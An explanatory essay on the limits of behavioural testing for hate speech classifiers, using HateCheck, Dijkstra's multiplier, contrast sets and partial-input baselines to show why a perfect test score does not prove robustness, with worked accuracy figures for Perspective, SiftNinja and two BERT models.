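# Why passing a test suite does not certify that a classifier is robust

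## How HateCheck tests a hate speech classifier

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels text as hateful or non-hateful. Social media platforms use such programs to moderate posts, and researchers use them to study how hate spreads online. One way to check a classifier is with a behavioural test suite. People write inputs whose correct labels they already know, run the classifier on them and count the mistakes. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) presents a suite of this kind for English, which researchers still use. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, ran a dozen classifiers on it, and the best of them got nearly every case right. Whether that score shows the classifier is robust depends on what the suite contains and how its makers chose the contents.

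### Scores, cutoffs and held-out test sets

Many classifiers return a score, which becomes a label only when someone picks a cutoff. Perspective, a service from Google's unit Jigsaw, gives a text percentage scores for attributes such as "toxicity" and "identity attack". Röttger and colleagues used the "identity attack" score with a cutoff of 50%. A lower cutoff would catch more hate but also flag more innocent posts, so the same program can behave quite differently depending on the cutoff. (Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day.) The newer systems that Paschalides and colleagues compared take a text, a question, a list of allowed answers and, optionally, a definition of hate speech. They return one answer, with a score for each option.

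Developers usually judge a classifier on a held-out test set. Someone collects many posts, has annotators label them, and sets some aside before training. The label that counts as correct for a post is its gold label. After training, the developers run the classifier on the held-out posts and compare its labels with the gold ones.

Accuracy, the share of matching labels, is the obvious summary and a poor one when hate is rare. Thomas Davidson and colleagues collected a widely used set of 24,783 tweets in 2017, of which 5.8% have the gold label hateful. A program that labels everything non-hateful is 94.2% accurate on it. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision (of the posts the classifier labels hateful, how many are) with recall (of the hateful posts, how many it labels hateful):

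F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The do-nothing program gets a macro-F1 of about 0.49 on Davidson's tweets, which is appropriately low.

F1 also can't reveal gaps that the training and test data share because they come from the same source. Davidson and colleagues found their tweets by searching Twitter for words from a hate speech lexicon and then sampling from the users who turned up. Suppose nearly every tweet with a certain slur in such a collection is hateful, because the sample includes few people who use the word about themselves. A classifier that always treats the slur as hateful would score well on the held-out tweets, even though it would fail on the people the sample missed. Röttger and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this kind of error, with classifiers overreacting to mere names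 of groups, such as "gay" or "black".

Testing a classifier on a different dataset can expose such gaps. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, separately on three hate speech datasets, and each version reached a macro-F1 of .80 to .82 on the held-out part of its own dataset. The version trained on MHS, a dataset of social media comments, then scored .273 on HateCheck, where labelling everything non-hateful would score about .24. Some of that drop may not be due to the classifier. The datasets differ in their definitions of hate, their sources and their annotators at the same time, and the researchers warn against attributing the drop to any one of these.

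### Behavioural testing

Software engineers have long used behavioural, or black-box, testing, which checks what a program returns for chosen inputs and ignores how it works inside. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language software with a method called CheckList. A tester draws up a table with capabilities as rows, such as handling negation or recognising names, and three types of test as columns, then tries to fill the cells. Tests of Google's commercial sentiment analysis service, which decides whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, illustrate each type.

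A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. For example, "I didn't love the food" must be classified as negative. The service failed 76.4% of cases like this.

An invariance test changes a part of the input that should not affect the output, then compares the outputs before and after. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the sentiment, but it changed the service's prediction 20.8% of the time.

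In a directional expectation test, the tester changes an input in a way that should move the output in one direction, or at least not in the other. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues found that it did in 34.6% of cases, even though they ignored shifts of 0.1 or less.

HateCheck uses minimum functionality tests, which check whether the classifier's prediction for each text matches a gold label. Invariance and directional tests don't need gold labels because they compare a program's outputs on different inputs with each other.

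CheckList also provided a clear example of a model that scored well on held-out data despite a weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It was right on 91.5% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation, but failed on 84.8% of purpose-written sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Presumably BERT could classify most of the negated sentences in the film reviews correctly without handling negation in general.

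### What counts as hate

A test case can have a known right answer only if hate speech is defined. Röttger and colleagues define it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. The protected characteristics are race, religion, national or ethnic origin, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, age, pregnancy and family status, a list that follows British, American and EU equality law.

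HateCheck labels abuse as hateful only if it targets a protected group. "Artists are parasites to our society" has the gold label non-hateful because artists are a profession. A case that wishes death on all capitalists is also labeled non-hateful. Many platforms would want to remove that one, so a classifier that flags it may be doing what its owner wants, but the flag counts as an error on HateCheck.

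Other definitions of hate speech differ from HateCheck's over who is protected. *xList-Hate* (2026) finds that legal standards, platform policies and other frameworks share two conditions, a protected target and hostile content, and HateCheck's definition includes both. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, compared 20 definitions, including HateCheck's, and advise against basing a definition on "protected groups" because the list changes with culture and law. The Dynamic dataset, which Paschalides and colleagues also used, leaves out attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Taken literally, HateCheck's definition covers such attacks, though the suite contains no tests of them. Whether a gold label is correct therefore depends on the definition, and so does any score computed from gold labels.

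### How the suite came together

Röttger and colleagues first chose which behaviours to test, then wrote the texts. They use "functionality" to mean one behaviour that a classifier should show, such as labelling negated hate as non-hateful. A functional test is the set of test cases for one functionality, and each test case is a short text with its gold label.

HateCheck drew its candidate functionalities from earlier research, especially papers that analysed classifiers' errors, and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations that deal with online hate. Most interviewees had no technical background, and most had been targets of online hate. They were asked what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal one would do. The most common complaint was that systems flag counter speech, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark in order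 to condemn it. Another interviewee explained that people phrase threats as general statements of what ought to happen because that is legally safer. Both observations became functional tests.

The search produced 59 candidate functionalities, and Röttger and colleagues kept 29, numbered F1 to F29. (The functionality F1 is unrelated to the F1 score.) Eighteen cover ways of expressing hate, and the other eleven cover non-hateful texts that resemble hate.

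| Class | Hateful tests | Non-hateful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | F1–F4 | |
| Threats | F5, F6 | |
| Slurs | F7 | F8 (words that merely look like slurs), F9 (reclaimed slurs) |
| Profanity | F10 | F11 |
| Pronoun reference ("…and I hate every one of them") | F12, F13 | |
| Negation | F14 | F15 |
| Phrasing as question or opinion | F16, F17 | |
| Neutral or positive mention of a group | | F18, F19 |
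| Counter speech | | F20, F21 |
| Abuse of objects, individuals, unprotected groups | | F22–F24 |
| Altered spelling | F25–F29 | |

All the cases within one functional test share the same gold label. For example, F15 contains only non-hateful texts and F14 only hateful ones. A classifier that labels everything hateful would pass eighteen of the tests perfectly, and only the other eleven, which contain non-hateful texts, would reveal its errors.

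Röttger and colleagues wrote the non-hateful cases as contrast cases by changing a hateful text just enough to reverse its label. Their example pairs "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants". The first row of the table below gives the general form of that pair, and the other two rows match the wording of cases in the suite.

| Hateful | Non-hateful | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate [IDENTITY]." (F1) | "I love [IDENTITY]." (F19) | The verb |
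| "You [IDENTITY] make me sick." (F1) | "You make me sick." (F23) | The group is gone; the insult remains |
| "[IDENTITY] are disgusting." (F2) | "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." (F21) | The speaker objects to the insult |

A classifier that flags any group name near an ugly word gets every example in the left-hand column right. It also gets the first two contrasts right, since "I love" is not ugly and "You make me sick" names no group. It gets the third wrong because the group name and the ugly word are both still there. Each contrast exposes a different shortcut, so a suite with only one kind of contrast would not detect the other shortcuts.

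The slot [IDENTITY] marks a template, a sentence frame that a script fills with different groups. HateCheck uses seven: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, opens with "I hate women." and repeats the sentence for the other six groups. It then does the same with "I really can't stand [IDENTITY] like you.", followed by sentences using "I despise", "I detest" and "I absolutely loathe". The 140 cases of F1 come from 20 frames with seven fillings each. Because only the group changes, templates make it easy to see whether a classifier protects some groups less well than others. They also make the number of cases much larger than the number of different sentences. HateCheck's 460 templates (some with a slot for slurs instead of groups) produced 3,495 cases, and the team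 wrote another 406 one by one, for a total of 3,901.

Ten trained annotators then labelled the cases, with five annotators per case. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. At least four of the five annotators chose the intended gold label for all but 22 cases. Röttger and colleagues removed those 22 and every other case from the same templates, to keep the number of cases equal across groups. This removed 173 cases in total and left 3,728, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are non-hateful.

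Annotators agree far less on ordinary posts. In another common dataset, about 100,000 tweets that Antigoni Founta and colleagues published in 2018, four out of five annotators agreed on only 55.9% of the tweets. They chose among four labels instead of two, so the comparison is rough. HateCheck's cases are clear because its makers wrote them to be clear and discarded those that weren't.

Two figures summarise a classifier's results. Hateful accuracy, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of the 2,563 hateful cases that the classifier labels hateful. Non-hateful accuracy, also called specificity or the true negative rate, is the share of the 1,165 non-hateful cases that it labels non-hateful. Tests with more cases count more in these figures. The four tests on group mentions and counter speech contain 629 cases, more than half of the non-hateful total, while F8 has only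 30.

### What the suite leaves out

Two rules cut the list from 59 functionalities to 29. The first limited HateCheck to single English texts, which excludes images, other languages, and remarks whose meaning depends on the surrounding conversation.

The second rule was to include only functionalities with a clear gold label. This excluded humour, because whether a joke about a group is hateful is "a value judgment thing", as one interviewee told Röttger and colleagues. The rule makes the scores meaningful, since nobody can mark a classifier wrong on a question without an agreed answer. It also removes disputed posts, which are presumably the ones human moderators find hardest.

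HateCheck's test cases don't cover everything in its definition of hate speech. The definition includes age and pregnancy among the protected characteristics, but no test case concerns hate against old people or pregnant women. The suite also omits hate that combines characteristics, such as abuse of black women as black women, although interviewees brought it up. It has two or three slurs for each group, and its texts date from late 2020, so they contain no expressions coined since.

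Later suites fill some of the gaps. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 functional tests in most of them. It omits reclaimed slurs and slur homonyms because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) keeps HateCheck's definition of hate speech, but local experts chose the protected groups, guided by each country's legislation. The lists include people living with HIV for Vietnam and the Philippines but not for Thailand, and disabled people for every country except Indonesia. A high score on the English HateCheck does not measure how well a classifier handles these other languages or each country's list of protected groups.

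To call a classifier robust is to claim that it is correct across a stated range of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tested. Without a stated range, the claim has no definite meaning. For example, "robust to misspelling" could cover only the five kinds of altered spelling in F25 to F29, or anything a human reader can still decipher. Certifying a claim means establishing it for the whole range, by exhaustive testing, by proof, or by random sampling with a stated probability of error. HateCheck exhaustively tests only its own 3,728 texts, and Röttger and colleagues caution against reading a good result as evidence of general strength.

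## Why passing a finite set of tests does not prove a general claim

Suppose someone claims that a classifier is right on every text in some range, such as all English posts of up to fifty words. A thousand correctly labelled texts don't prove the claim, because it also covers every other text in the range, and a single mislabelled one would refute it.

Let c(x) be the classifier's label for a text x, and g(x) the correct label. The claim is that c(x) = g(x) for every x in R, the range of texts it covers. A test suite compares the two labels on a finite set of texts T inside R. A single disagreement in T disproves the claim, but agreement on all of T implies nothing about the rest of R. Testing could prove the claim only if the suite contained all of R, which is feasible only for narrow ranges.

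### A perfect score from a table of answers

Suppose a program stores the 3,728 HateCheck texts in a table with their gold labels. It returns the stored label for any text in the table and "non-hateful" for any other text. The program scores 100% on all 29 of HateCheck's functional tests, but it labels every hateful text outside the suite non-hateful, including "I hate old people."

Changing the program's default label from "not hateful" to "hateful" leaves its HateCheck score at 100%, but the program then flags recipes and weather reports. The two versions give opposite labels to every text outside the suite, so a classifier with a perfect score may catch all other hate or none of it.

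Nobody would deploy either program, and the example shows only that inferring a general claim from a perfect score requires another premise, roughly that whatever made the classifier right on these sentences also makes it right on others. This premise may be quite plausible for a classifier that never had access to the suite during training. But the score alone can't establish it, because the answer table gets the same score even though the premise is false for it. How much a pass should raise anyone's confidence is a separate, statistical question.

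### Dijkstra's multiplier

Programmers know the asymmetry from *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969) by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each number has 2^27 possible values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. In another manuscript, *On the reliability of programs*, he calculates the time at 2^14 multiplications per second as 2^54 / 2^14 = 2^40 seconds, or roughly 30,000 years.

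The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime. Dijkstra still required every one to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" relies on the circuit for whatever values a and b turn out to have. A moderation team is in a similar position, since it doesn't know what people will post tomorrow.

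There are far more possible texts than test cases. HateCheck's cases average just under nine words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^32 strings of eight words. If only one string in a trillion were a sensible sentence, 10^20 sentences would remain, and a classifier that handled a million per second would need about three million years to label them.

Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". This applies when the tester treats the program as a black box, a condition people often leave out when they quote him. *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) explains that someone who studies a program's structure may be able to argue, without running every case, that if certain cases work, all the others must too. Dijkstra thought that for well-structured programs the number of necessary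 tests could fall to zero. In *Structured programming*, a working paper from August 1969, he concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

HateCheck tests classifiers as black boxes, so Dijkstra's condition holds. Looking inside a classifier also helps less than looking inside a multiplier, because multiplication has an exact definition to prove things against, while definitions of hate speech must be interpreted by people. Mathematical proofs about classifiers exist, but for much narrower claims.

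The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists several exceptions to Dijkstra's line, even for black boxes. If a function has few possible inputs, one can try them all. Any passed test also rules out a bug on that particular input. And if someone has proved that all inputs in a class behave alike, one test per class is enough.

Nobody has proved that trained classifiers treat all the fillings of a HateCheck template alike, and some don't. A classifier that catches "[IDENTITY] are disgusting." for women may miss the same sentence about disabled people. Röttger and colleagues trained a version of BERT on the Founta tweets and tested it on 421 template cases per group, identical except for the group named. It was right on 74.3% of the cases about gay people and 37.1% of those about disabled people.

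Dijkstra's argument fits classifiers imperfectly in one respect, because he wanted flawless programs and nobody expects a hate speech classifier to be perfect. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, he mocks programmers who excuse a failure as a very special case, but for a classifier that excuse is sometimes fair. A claim such as "right on 98% of the posts in R" can be true even if the classifier gets one post wrong. Passing a hand-made suite doesn't prove this weaker claim either, as the answer table shows, but a random sample can support it by bounding the error rate with a stated probability. Dijkstra dismissed random sampling as hopelessly inadequate, which is correct if the goal is to rule out every error but too harsh if the goal is to estimate how common errors are.

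A faulty software repair can pass its tests. In SWE-Bench Verified, AI systems repair faults in real Python programs, and a repair counts as successful if it passes the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that strengthening those tests cut the systems' average success rate by 14.56 percentage points. If the added tests are sound, about one task in seven had counted as solved although the repair was wrong. On part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the drop was a similar 16.46 points, so difficult tasks don't guarantee strong tests.

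### A dataset that passes its check

The same gap appears when researchers test a dataset instead of a program. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) examines a common check for flawed datasets. Its main example is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

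Nobody should be able to tell whether a premise supports or contradicts a hypothesis by reading only the hypothesis. So researchers check a dataset for giveaways by hiding the premises and training a model on the hypotheses alone. If the model's accuracy is high, the dataset contains giveaways, such as words that annotators tended to use when they wrote contradictions. If its accuracy is near chance, the dataset may still contain giveaways that the model did not find.

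Feng and colleagues built a dataset that shows why passing a test doesn't prove a general claim. They copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A pair might now have the premise "Entailment", the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" and the label entailment. A model that receives only hypotheses can't beat chance, because each hypothesis occurs once with every label, so the dataset passes the hypothesis-only check. Yet a model that receives the whole pair can score 100% just by reading the label from the premise.

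One could catch this by also training a model on the premises alone. Feng and colleagues therefore made a second version that passes both checks. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and only the combination gives away the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
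| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains all three labels, so neither code word is any use without the other.

These datasets are artificial, but SNLI itself has a milder version of the problem. A BERT model given only the hypothesis classified 70.1% of the examples correctly. Researchers had been calling the examples that such a model gets wrong "hard", assuming they require real inference. When Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the premise to the input, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the examples that were "hard" for their hypothesis-only model.

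In one newly solved example, the model was given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." and the extra word "camera", and it correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training examples were about children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying. Feng and colleagues think the noun is useless to a human but the pattern reveals the answer to the model. The word is arguably weak evidence against crying, since people tend to smile at cameras. But a model that answers from one noun isn't comparing two sentences, which is what the "hard" examples were supposed to require.

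Feng and colleagues argue that adding more checks is not enough, because nobody can list all the shortcuts a model might use. By their reasoning, if people could write down every test a language model needs to pass, they would already have a set of rules that solves the task. Similarly, an answer table built from a suite that contained every possible text with its correct label would be a perfect classifier, and there would be no need to train one.

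### Negative predictive power

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) named this limit in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked researchers to slightly edit examples from existing test sets, usually so that the correct label changed. For example, a few substitutions turn a negative film review that ends in "it all fails miserably" into a positive one. The edited versions of one example form its contrast set. HateCheck's contrast cases follow the same idea, but Röttger and colleagues wrote both the hateful and the non-hateful texts themselves.

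Gardner and colleagues start with an example x and consider all the texts x′ within a small distance ε of it, d(x, x′) < ε. The correct labels of these texts make up the local decision boundary around x, and a contrast set is a sample of the texts. The researchers had no formula for d and relied on experts to judge what counts as a small edit. A model has contrast consistency at x if it labels every text in the contrast set correctly. In the reported results, it must also label x itself correctly.

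"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" says that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A wrong answer proves that the model deviates from the correct decision boundary near the original test example, but right answers can't confirm that it follows the boundary there, because nobody can label every nearby text.

Gardner and colleagues also describe a contrast set as giving an upper bound on how well a model matches the true boundary. A model is locally right at x if it labels every text in the neighbourhood of x correctly, and consistent at x if it labels every text in the contrast set correctly. The contrast set is part of the neighbourhood, so a model that is locally right is also consistent. The share of examples where the model is locally right therefore can't exceed the share where it is consistent. It can be lower, because a consistent model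 may still mislabel texts in the neighbourhood that the contrast set leaves out.

On IMDb film reviews, for instance, BERT was right on 93.8% of the original test reviews, but its contrast consistency was 77.8% over 488 pairs of original and edited reviews. It was therefore locally right at no more than 77.8% of those reviews. The true figure could be far lower, since these tests set no lower bound. Testing more edits per review could only reduce the consistency or leave it unchanged.

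The bound applies to this all-or-nothing measure and not to ordinary accuracy. A model might classify 98 of a review's hundred possible small edits correctly. If the expert happens to choose the other two, the model's accuracy is 0% on the edited texts but 98% across the neighbourhood. The bound on consistency still holds, because a model that gets those two edits wrong isn't locally right.

Gardner and colleagues use "negative predictive power" to mean that passing a test set does not confirm that a classifier is robust. The unrelated medical term "negative predictive value" means nearly the opposite. It measures how far a doctor can trust a negative result, as the share of people with that result who don't have the disease. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, 50 of them are ill, and the test misses five of those. If 900 of the 950 healthy people also test negative, the negative predictive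 value is 900/905, or 99.4%. Calculating a similar figure for HateCheck would require a large collection of classifiers and an independent way to find out which of those that passed are robust.

### Whether a pass shows "the absence of a particular weakness"

Röttger and colleagues borrow the term from Gardner and colleagues but explain it differently. They write that a good result on a functional test "only reveals the absence of a particular weakness" and doesn't necessarily show a strength that generalises. This claims more for a pass than Gardner and colleagues' version, in which a pass confirms nothing about the untested neighbours.

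Whether a pass shows that a classifier lacks a weakness depends on what "weakness" means. Suppose it means a tendency to mislabel negated hate, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die." A classifier without this weakness labels negated hate correctly in general, which is exactly the kind of strength that Röttger and colleagues say a pass may not show. The answer table passes the test for negated hate (F15) and still has the weakness. A pass guarantees that the weakness is absent only if "weakness" means failure on these particular test cases, and then the claim just restates the score.

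HateCheck's results for reclaimed slurs (F9) show how a classifier could pass a narrow test and still have the weakness being tested. The test has 81 cases built around five words. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service from Two Hat, was right on all 15 cases with "b*tch" and wrong on all 66 cases with the other four words. If the test had covered only "b*tch", SiftNinja would have had a perfect score, and readers who treat a pass as proof that a weakness is absent would have wrongly concluded that it had no trouble with reclaimed slurs.

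*Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) states that suites point out problems "only for the specific cases they assess". *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) describes another gap, between the set of behaviours a suite covers (𝒯) and the set of all behaviours that matter (𝒫), where 𝒯 ⊂ 𝒫. Some of the behaviours missing from HateCheck, such as humour, are known, but 𝒫 is hypothetical and nobody has the full list. A classifier with a perfect score may therefore fail on new examples of a behaviour the suite covers, or on a behaviour it omits.

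In their impact statement, Röttger and colleagues say they would consider it a misuse of HateCheck if researchers overextended claims about their classifiers based on its scores.

### Doubts about failures

A failure isn't quite conclusive either. It shows that a classifier is wrong about a text only if the gold label is right and the definition behind it is the appropriate one. Philosophers of science similarly point out that a failed prediction counts against the theory and the background assumptions together, so someone can always blame the assumptions. HateCheck's label for the death wish against capitalists could be disputed in this way. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* holds that tests can miss bugs but can't raise false alarms. That is fair for a program whose correct output is beyond dispute, but the correct label for a post is often open to dispute.

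Doubts about a failure are much easier to settle, though, because someone can read the text in question. HateCheck's annotators read every case to check its label and could also flag it as unrealistic. They flagged only 23 of the original 3,901 cases, and no two annotators flagged the same one. Such careful labelling makes the failures more credible, but it doesn't make a pass more conclusive, because the classifier could still fail on texts that weren't tested.

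A failed test also doesn't show what caused the failure. When Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, it correctly classified only five of the 133 negated hateful statements in F15 (3.8%). It may have ignored the negation, or reacted to a group name next to a word like "die", or both. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that black-box tests give only indirect insight into such causes, which could lie in the training data or in the model's design. But their two BERT classifiers had the same design and different training data, and they made different errors, so the data must matter.

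Those 128 errors prove only that Perspective mislabelled 128 sentences. The general claim "Perspective can't handle negation" also covers sentences that nobody tested, just as "Perspective handles negation" would have after a pass. With so many errors, the general claim is a good inference, but it isn't proven. A failure can, however, conclusively refute the claim that a classifier is always right.

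### Hand-picked cases and random samples

No finite test set can prove a claim about all inputs, so this limit is not unique to HateCheck. Gardner and colleagues say that ordinary held-out test sets have the same limit, and Röttger and colleagues say that all finite test sets have it "to some extent".

A held-out set and a test suite differ in how people choose the cases. If researchers draw a held-out set at random from a collection of posts, the error rate on that set estimates the error rate in the whole collection, though it doesn't show that the classifier is right on every post. HateCheck's cases aren't a random sample, and a classifier's overall score depends on which behaviours the researchers chose to include and how many sentences they wrote for each. Perspective was right on 76.6% of all HateCheck cases. If the suite had ten times as many cases of negated hate, and Perspective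 had done equally badly on the new ones, its score would have been about 59%. Neither number estimates Perspective's accuracy on real posts.

Hand-picking is nevertheless a good way to find errors. Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. It scored 95.7% on a standard test set. They then gave it pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks" in the first sentence and to "demanded" in the second. The parser got both sentences right in only 17.3% of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues doubt that ordinary test sets would have exposed this, because any one combination like "demanded talks with" is rare in them.

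Röttger and colleagues also designed HateCheck to target likely weaknesses in classifiers. A classifier could therefore do worse on HateCheck than on everyday posts, most of which contain no negated hate or quoted insults. It could also do better, because real posts contain jokes, new slang and disputed cases that the suite leaves out. Röttger and colleagues accordingly recommend using HateCheck alongside held-out sets of real hate speech, not as a substitute for them.

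## What accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases does and does not show

Röttger and colleagues first ran HateCheck on four classifiers. They tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021. The other two were BERT models they trained themselves, one on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets. Both datasets have more than two labels, so they merged every label except "hateful" into a single non-hateful label. Only 5.8% of the Davidson tweets and 5.0% of the Founta tweets were hateful, so they gave those tweets extra weight in training.

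On held-out tweets from their own datasets the two BERT models were almost level, with a macro-F1 of 0.708 and 0.703. The HateCheck results look less alike:

| Classifier | Hateful accuracy | Non-hateful accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Davidson) | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| BERT (Founta) | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% |

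These results are old, and newer classifiers do much better. They are still useful for learning to interpret HateCheck scores, because Röttger and colleagues published all 29 test results for each classifier and the four classifiers fail in different ways. Perspective caught nine in ten hateful cases but also flagged more than half of the non-hateful ones, while SiftNinja flagged almost nothing.

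### The total depends on the mix of cases

A program that labels every text hateful gets 2,563 of the 3,728 cases right. Its accuracy of 68.8% is higher than that of both BERT models, which look mediocre going by the last column, while Perspective looks decent and SiftNinja looks terrible.

The total is a weighted average of the other two columns. If p is the share of hateful cases in the test set, h the hateful accuracy and n the non-hateful accuracy, then

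total accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × n

In HateCheck, the share of hateful cases, p, is 0.688, so accuracy on hateful cases counts more than twice as much toward overall accuracy as accuracy on non-hateful cases. That share results from how Röttger and colleagues built the suite, not from how common hate is on any platform.

If the hateful share of cases is p = 0.058, as in the Davidson data, Perspective's overall accuracy is 0.058 × 89.5 + 0.942 × 48.2, or about 50.6%, and SiftNinja's is 0.058 × 9.0 + 0.942 × 86.6, or about 82.1%. SiftNinja scores far higher even though it missed 91% of the hateful cases and Perspective caught most of them. SiftNinja is ahead whenever fewer than about 32% of the cases are hateful.

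| Total accuracy if the share of hateful cases is… | 68.8% (HateCheck) | 50% | 5.8% (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Davidson) | 63% | 56% | 38% |
| BERT (Founta) | 60% | 57% | 49% |
| Perspective | 77% | 69% | 51% |
| SiftNinja | 33% | 48% | 82% |
| Always "hateful" | 69% | 50% | 6% |
| Always "non-hateful" | 31% | 50% | 94% |

The right-hand column assumes that these classifiers would be as accurate on ordinary tweets as on HateCheck's cases, and there's no reason to expect that, so it doesn't forecast how they would do on Twitter. HateCheck's non-hateful cases are contrast cases, written to resemble hate. Perspective was right on 95.4% of the insults aimed at objects (F22), such as "I really can't stand cauliflower", but on only 15.6% of the posts that quote hate in order to denounce it (F20). Real feeds presumably contain a lot more of the first kind. The 5.8% isn't the share of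 hate on Twitter either, since Davidson and colleagues didn't sample from Twitter as a whole. Reweighting only shows how much a total depends on the mix of cases.

The middle column partly fixes the problem. With equal shares, the formula reduces to (h + n) / 2, the average of the two accuracies, which researchers call balanced accuracy. A program that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, and adding cases of one label doesn't change the score as long as the classifier is as accurate on the new cases as on the old ones. The two BERT models switch order, though the gap is only about a point. SiftNinja scores below 50% because it flagged 13.4% of the non-hateful cases and only 9.0% of the hateful ones. More than half of its 156 false flags were on reclaimed slurs and on words that only look like slurs.

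Reporting accuracy separately for hateful and non-hateful cases is only a partial fix, because each average still depends on the mix of cases within that label. Perspective's 48.2% accuracy on non-hateful cases combines eleven tests, on which its scores ranged from 3.8% to 98.0%. Negated hate (F15) and the two kinds of counter speech (F20 and F21) account for 389 of its 603 errors on these cases. Weighting the eleven tests equally would raise its accuracy to 55.3% with the same answers.

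Averaging also gives missed hateful posts and wrongly flagged innocent ones equal weight. A platform that deletes flagged posts automatically should worry more about false flags than one that sends flagged posts to human moderators. Röttger and colleagues point out that false flags affect people who reclaim slurs, who often belong to the groups that the hate targets, and people who post counter speech to fight it. Perspective averages 69%, but so would a classifier that got 69% right on each label, and the two would moderate a comment section very differently. It's better to report both accuracies than any single number calculated from them.

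### Negation and profanity

Reading only one of the two accuracies can mislead people, even when both are published. SiftNinja flagged hardly any remarks about protected groups, friendly or not, and it scored 100% on five of the eleven non-hateful tests, including those for neutral and positive statements about these groups. Someone who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that it was good at telling friendly remarks about a group from attacks on it.

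The two negation tests are the clearest example. F14 contains hate phrased as a negated positive statement, such as "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter." F15 contains harmless negations of hateful statements, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die." Perspective was right on 96.4% of F14 and 3.8% of F15, while SiftNinja was right on 2.9% and 96.2%. Either test alone would make one of these classifiers appear to handle negation very well.

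The accuracies are easier to interpret when converted into the share of cases that each classifier flagged as hateful, which for a non-hateful test is 100% minus the accuracy. A classifier that can do the task should flag most hateful cases and few non-hateful ones.

| Share of cases flagged | Hateful negation (F14) | Harmless negation (F15) | Hateful profanity (F10) | Harmless profanity (F11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
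| BERT (Davidson) | 85.0% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 1.0% |
| BERT (Founta) | 60.7% | 88.0% | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| Perspective | 96.4% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| SiftNinja | 2.9% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

On the negation tests, Perspective flagged almost every statement and SiftNinja almost none, whether or not the statement was hateful. Each did well on one test because its usual answer was correct there. The BERT model trained on the Founta tweets did worse, flagging more of the harmless statements than of the hateful ones.

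A program that ignores the text and flags a random fraction q of all cases would have an expected accuracy of q on hateful cases and 1 − q on non-hateful cases, which always add up to 100%. High accuracy on one label is therefore not evidence of skill unless the accuracy on the other is also known. The relevant measure is how far the sum exceeds 100%, which equals the share of hateful cases flagged minus the share of non-hateful cases flagged. For Perspective, this difference is 0.2 percentage points on negation and 98 on profanity.

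Perspective's bias towards "hateful" seems to have appeared mainly when a text both named a group and contained harsh words. Its profanity results show that the bias wasn't general. Perspective flagged 98.6% of the strong expressions of hate in F1 and 46.0% of the positive statements in F19, such as "I love [IDENTITY]," so it distinguished the two only partly. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets flagged 88.6% of F1 and 78.3% of F19, so most of its apparent success on F1 was probably due to the group's name.

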